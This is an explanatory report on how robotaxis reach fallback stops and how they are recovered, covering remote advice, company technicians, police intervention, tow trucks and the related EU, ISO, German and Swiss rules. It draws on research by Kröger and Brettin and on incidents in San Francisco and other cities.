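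Cities could adapt this idea by reserving a few kerb spaces near junctions where robotaxis often stall. Each space would take room from parking or deliveries and would be useless whenever somebody else parked in it. To choose good locations, a city would need to know exactly where the long stops happen, which is part of the data San Francisco has been trying to get.

### Driving only where an acceptable stop is possible

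Brettin and colleagues (2026) propose that a vehicle should operate only where it can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. They developed the idea for cars that rely on remote help. Suppose an automated car comes to roadworks outside its operational design domain, and a person guides it through remotely. If the connection fails halfway, the car is left in a place its own system was not designed to handle. It could hit a worker, or brake so hard that somebody runs into it.

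The researchers propose giving remote operation its own domain, limited to conditions in which onboard equipment can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. In their example, the automated system can drive on a highway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather. The remote system can also operate there in rain, because the vehicle can still stop safely if the connection fails. Neither system can operate in snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

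The proposal removes the need for a perfect connection, which nobody can guarantee, but it requires the manufacturer to build a stopping system that works in some of the conditions where the main one failed. The researchers acknowledge that this would in effect be a level 4 system. It may be easier to build than a full driving system, since it only has to stop the car safely. Their paper presents an illustrative case rather than a test on a real vehicle. It also leaves open what counts as an adequate stop, which would determine how the rule applied to narrow streets.

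A 150-metre street might have parked cars on both sides and one lane between them. If an acceptable stop must leave room for other traffic, robotaxis could not stop acceptably on most of the street, and a strict rule would keep them out of it. If any slow, controlled stop is acceptable, they could stop anywhere on the street, and the rule would change nothing.

A more useful test would be how far the car could ever be from a place where others can pass. If the street has a usable gap or driveway every 40 metres, a car that can drive in both directions is never more than 20 metres from one, except perhaps near the ends. At 5 km/h, it would get there within about 14 seconds. A car that can only go forwards might have to cover the full 40 metres, which would take about 29 seconds. The route planner could check this before the car enters the street if it has recent information about parked vehicles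 and the car has permission to use any private driveway.

Streets that look similar on a map would often get different results under the test. Drivers in Franklin Hills in Los Angeles already back into driveways to let one another pass, so a robotaxi that could do the same might qualify. Elder Street would be harder, because a car may have to reverse its whole length. A robotaxi might qualify there only if it could do that reliably on its own. It would be sensible to have a remote helper ready before the car enters, but that would not meet Brettin and colleagues' condition, because the connection could fail.

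Keeping robotaxis out of every street they can't handle would also deprive residents of a service. A passenger who can walk may not mind being dropped at the corner, but a wheelchair user may have ordered the car to cover those last 100 metres. Tandon and colleagues argue that such passengers need reliable access to a suitable kerb. A company could start by banning empty cars and through trips from these streets, since neither has to be there. It could then allow pick-ups and drop-offs for passengers who need them, but only when the street is quiet and in cars that have proved able to get back out.

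## Getting a stopped car moving again

By SAE's definition, a fallback ends when the car reaches a minimal risk condition, but the car can keep holding up the traffic behind it until it leaves. A stop can also become more dangerous over time, for instance when traffic speeds up again around a car that halted in a jam. *Automated vehicles*, a 2026 preprint by Wolfgang Kröger and Leon Brettin, found that laws and standards give little detail on how a car should leave a fallback stop, and none on how to remove a car that can't be fixed on the spot.

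### Reasons for the stop

Kröger and Brettin list 27 reasons for a fallback stop, in three groups:

- **Problems within the operational design domain (17 reasons).** These include crashes, faulty sensors, software errors, lost radio connections, fog, objects in the road and roadworks with special signals.
- **Problems at the edge of the domain (4 reasons).** The car may leave its domain without a driver taking over, for example, or meet incorrect signs or markings.
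- **Problems the designers did not allow for (6 reasons).** These include misbehaving passengers and changed conditions that no software update has covered.

A rearranged junction could belong in any of the three groups, as roadworks, incorrect markings or a change that no update covered. The list does not include awkward streets that have not changed, such as narrow dead ends, by name, although the researchers do mention cars that are "stuck". The reason for the stop largely determines what has to happen before the car can leave, since fog may lift within the hour but a dead end will remain.

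### Staying, rejoining or limping

In Kröger and Brettin's standard case, a remote operator works out why the car stopped and does a "health check" to confirm that the cause has gone. If so, the car can rejoin traffic. Otherwise, the operator has to have the car removed or decide whether it can "limp" a short way with reduced abilities.

The check is difficult because most of the operator's information comes from the stopped car, whose sensors may be the reason it stopped. The operator may also be supervising several cars, or may have had nothing to do for hours before a sudden emergency. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely, though less likely as operators gain experience.

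The best option depends on the road as well as the cause:

| Where the car stopped | After a fault | After a domain limit or an unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | See whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether the trip can continue |
| Motorway shoulder | Compare staying, rejoining and limping to an exit | Rejoin only if the cause has gone and merging is safe enough |
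| Lane of a city or rural road | Move aside unless moving adds risk | Consider moving aside slowly, even outside the domain |
| Beside a city or rural road | Wait, and arrange a repair | Rejoin if the cause has gone, or wait for help |

A working car stopped on a motorway shoulder may do best to stay there, because it would have to merge with fast traffic from a standstill. Moving a car out of a live lane is also risky, because the remote operator's connection may fail halfway and other drivers, who by then expect the car to stay put, may not be ready for it to move.

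### A power failure, step by step

To explore these choices, Kröger and Brettin used scenario trees. Each tree starts with one cause and branches at a series of yes/no questions until it reaches an end state. Groups of up to eight specialists helped to build trees for five of the causes in two brainstorming sessions. One tree starts with a failure of the car's internal power supply. For a robotaxi on a city street, a path through such a tree might look like this (the street and the answers are invented):

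1. **Does a backup supply take over?** Yes, so the car can still steer, brake and communicate.
2. **Can it reach the roadside at once?** No, parked cars fill the kerb. It stops in its lane with its hazard lights on.
3. **Does its connection work?** Yes, so a remote operator can examine the fault.
4. **Has the cause gone?** No, the main supply is still dead, so the car cannot resume its trip.
5. **Is there a better place within reach?** Yes, a loading bay 80 metres ahead.
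6. **Is moving there safer than staying?** Yes, because the route is clear and the backup has plenty of charge.
7. **End state:** the car limps to the bay and waits for a technician.

If the answer at step 5 or 6 were "no", the car would stay in the lane until a tow truck came. Step 6 is the hardest to answer because the car would be driving on its last source of power, and if that failed too, it could stop somewhere worse. Kröger and Brettin point out that existing rules do not cover a car in this condition.

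In most of the cases studied, the car could stop safely. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside its design limits, which raises the question of whether somebody should monitor such cars continuously. Many paths ended with the car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The trees are useful for finding gaps in a recovery plan, but they don't show how likely each ending is.

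The analysis covers privately owned cars, but the health check and the three options apply equally to robotaxis. The main difference is who can help. A private car may have a licensed driver on board, while a robotaxi is often empty, but a robotaxi company can employ technicians and learn from thousands of earlier stops. A road shoulder also may not have room for several cars from the same fleet. Kröger and Brettin compare the options by safety risk, so a robotaxi company would have to add delay to others to the comparison.

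### Who may restart the car

The EU's 2022 regulation allows a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause is gone. The confirmation can come from the system's own checks, an operator on board, a remote operator, or a combination of these. ISO 23793-1, the standard for fallback stops, always requires a person to interact with the system before the car resumes, so a car that cleared itself could satisfy the EU regulation but not the ISO standard.

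The EU condition that the cause of a stop must be gone before the car restarts is hard to apply to a car that stopped because of a street layout. If the "cause" is the layout, the car could never restart, because the layout will not go away. It is more practical to treat the software's uncertainty as the cause, since a remote helper's advice can remove it, but the safety check then has to cover the quality of that advice.

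German and Swiss rules describe the remote supervisor's job in more detail. In both countries, the stopped car proposes manoeuvres, and the supervisor checks them and approves one. If a stopped car in Germany requests an alternative, the supervisor has to suggest one, but the car can carry it out only if the automated driving system accepts it. This could lead to a stalemate like the one in the Atlanta car park, where the car did not follow the helper's suggestion, although the German procedure allows the system to be switched off if necessary. In Switzerland, if the system can't get the car moving, only a driver at the scene may move it.

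### Five ways to recover a car

**New remote advice** is usually the quickest way to get the car moving because nobody has to travel. Nearly all the long stops that Waymo logged during San Francisco's power cut ended without anyone going to the car. It needs a working connection, an available helper and a car that accepts the advice.

Remote driving could free a car that rejects remote advice, but it depends on the connection even more than advice does. Of the companies that replied to Senator Markey, only Tesla allows remote driving, and none gave a typical time for recovering a car this way.

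**A company technician** can drive the car away or deal with a fault on the spot. Waymo reported 58 retrievals in the first half of 2023, averaging about 10 minutes. That average is hard to compare with the length of a blockage without knowing when the timing started. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, August 2023) cites city records of incidents lasting from minutes to hours.

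During the power cut, at least 63 stops in one day ended in a manual retrieval, more than in that entire six-month period, although the fleet had also grown. If ten technicians had each needed 40 minutes per car, including travel through the jam, they would have taken more than four hours to collect 63 cars. Waymo made retrieval less urgent by having its cars pull over and park, then returning them to depots in waves.

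**A police officer or firefighter** can also take the wheel, but can't simply get in and drive. The gear selector and parking brake do not respond while the car is in autonomous mode. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), written for its Jaguar cars, gives this procedure:

1. Call Waymo's emergency hotline, or press a button on the steering wheel to request a call in the car.
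2. Give a name and agency, and ask for manual mode. A caller on the hotline must also give the car's number plate or location.
3. Follow the instructions, which may include proving one's identity.
4. Try to change gear. If the gears respond, the car is in manual mode.

Opening a door keeps the car from driving itself in the meantime. The officer who moved the Waymo in Austin took less than two minutes. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) describes a more unusual recovery on Interstate 280 in California, where a highway patrol officer got permission from Waymo's dispatch, drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot. Waymo later sent a private tow truck to collect it, according to the Mountain View Voice.

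These recoveries depended on Waymo answering promptly. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, told the March 2026 hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that one member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold during the power cut. If the total for the city's 31 hotline calls includes that one, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the law requires a response within 30 seconds, so even the typical call was probably far too slow, and a trained officer beside the car could have done little to speed it up.

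**A tow truck** is the last resort when the car cannot drive. It should be a flatbed, because towing a Waymo Jaguar on its wheels can seriously damage it. The car's 12-volt supply must work before anyone can shift it out of park, so a car that has lost all power is hard to push aside. If an airbag inflates in a crash, the motors shut down and manual mode will not help. In an emergency, if crews cannot contact Waymo, its guide allows them to move the car by any appropriate means, although this will probably damage the sensors.

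Some stopped cars only need someone to close a door. A Waymo cannot drive with a door open, so the company pays tow-truck drivers more than $20 to close it, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. The car can also play a message asking passers-by to do it.

The times on record come from different cities and do not all start at the same moment:

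| Method | Times on record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote advice | Usually seconds; about 10 minutes for Zoox cars at a Las Vegas police scene | Queues and lost connections |
| Remote driving | No typical time published | Lost connections |
| Company technician | About 10 minutes on average in early 2023; an estimated 54 minutes in the Atlanta floods | Travel through traffic |
| Police officer or firefighter | Under two minutes after arrival in Austin | Needs the company's permission |
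| Tow truck | About 45 minutes at the Miami ramp | Travel, and space for a flatbed |

The Austin time excludes the officer's journey, but the Miami time covers the whole wait. A useful public record would give the time from the start of the blockage until the lane was clear, whichever method the company used.

### Should emergency crews move robotaxis?

San Francisco officials have objected to this work for years. At a meeting with the state regulator in August 2023, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles", KUNC reported. In its presentation, the city explained that an officer directing traffic can guide a human driver with eye contact and a gesture, but cannot safely leave the junction to talk to a remote adviser about one car. The city also complained that each company required separate training, and that the training did not address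 the problems crews were having.

After the power cut, Carroll called the city's crews "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. She considered this untenable because it could delay the response to life-threatening calls. According to Futurism, she said police had helped clear Waymos at at least four junctions by calling the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. This range of help may partly explain why the city's count was higher than Waymo's.

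Waymo's main response has been training and a larger support operation. By mid-2023 it had trained 2,500 emergency workers, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments. After the power cut, Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* reported a worldwide total of more than 25,000. Waymo also offers a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, a US road safety group. Its three modules cover how the cars behave, how to approach them, and how to free passengers or disconnect the battery, according to Smart Cities Dive. EMS1 adds that the course is also for tow operators and supplements in-person training.

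Some cities have procedures for moving stopped driverless cars. A 2024 training bulletin from the Culver City Police Department explained how to request manual mode and move a Waymo out of the road. In Austin, the county ambulance service told The Texas Tribune that its crews train for stopped driverless cars and that the March 2026 blockage had ended quickly. But Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the city's school police, said the last thing he would want during an incident at a school was a driverless car blocking emergency crews. Austin has little power to set its own rules, because Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017.

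At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives agreed with San Francisco's main complaint, that removing disabled cars depended too much on emergency crews, according to SFCTA. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, accepted full responsibility for that evening's communication failures. The company said it had since trained its hotline staff further, but would not say when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

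Training emergency workers to move stopped cars is still worthwhile, because the nearest officer may be able to clear a street long before a technician arrives. But the company saves money each time a public employee does this, so it has less reason to prevent the next stop. Writing for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith argues that emergency crews in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the companies that develop and operate driverless cars. A city could let its officers move a car in an emergency and charge the company for their time, much as a driver usually pays for a tow after a breakdown. The fee would have to be more than the company would spend on recovering the car itself, so that it never saved money by waiting for the police.

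Federal officials have also put the responsibility on the companies. In a letter of 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called driverless cars' inability to respond properly at emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and gave developers until the end of the month to explain how they would fix it. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail. How the agency would punish a company for the same thing is unclear, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

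Later that month Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from the San Francisco area, announced a bill that would require robotaxi companies to communicate better with emergency workers. The city's mayor and its current fire chief support it, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). Better communication would shorten the wait for manual mode, but an officer would still have to drive the car. California's requirement for local company technicians would relieve officers of more of that work, but it does not take effect until July 2028.
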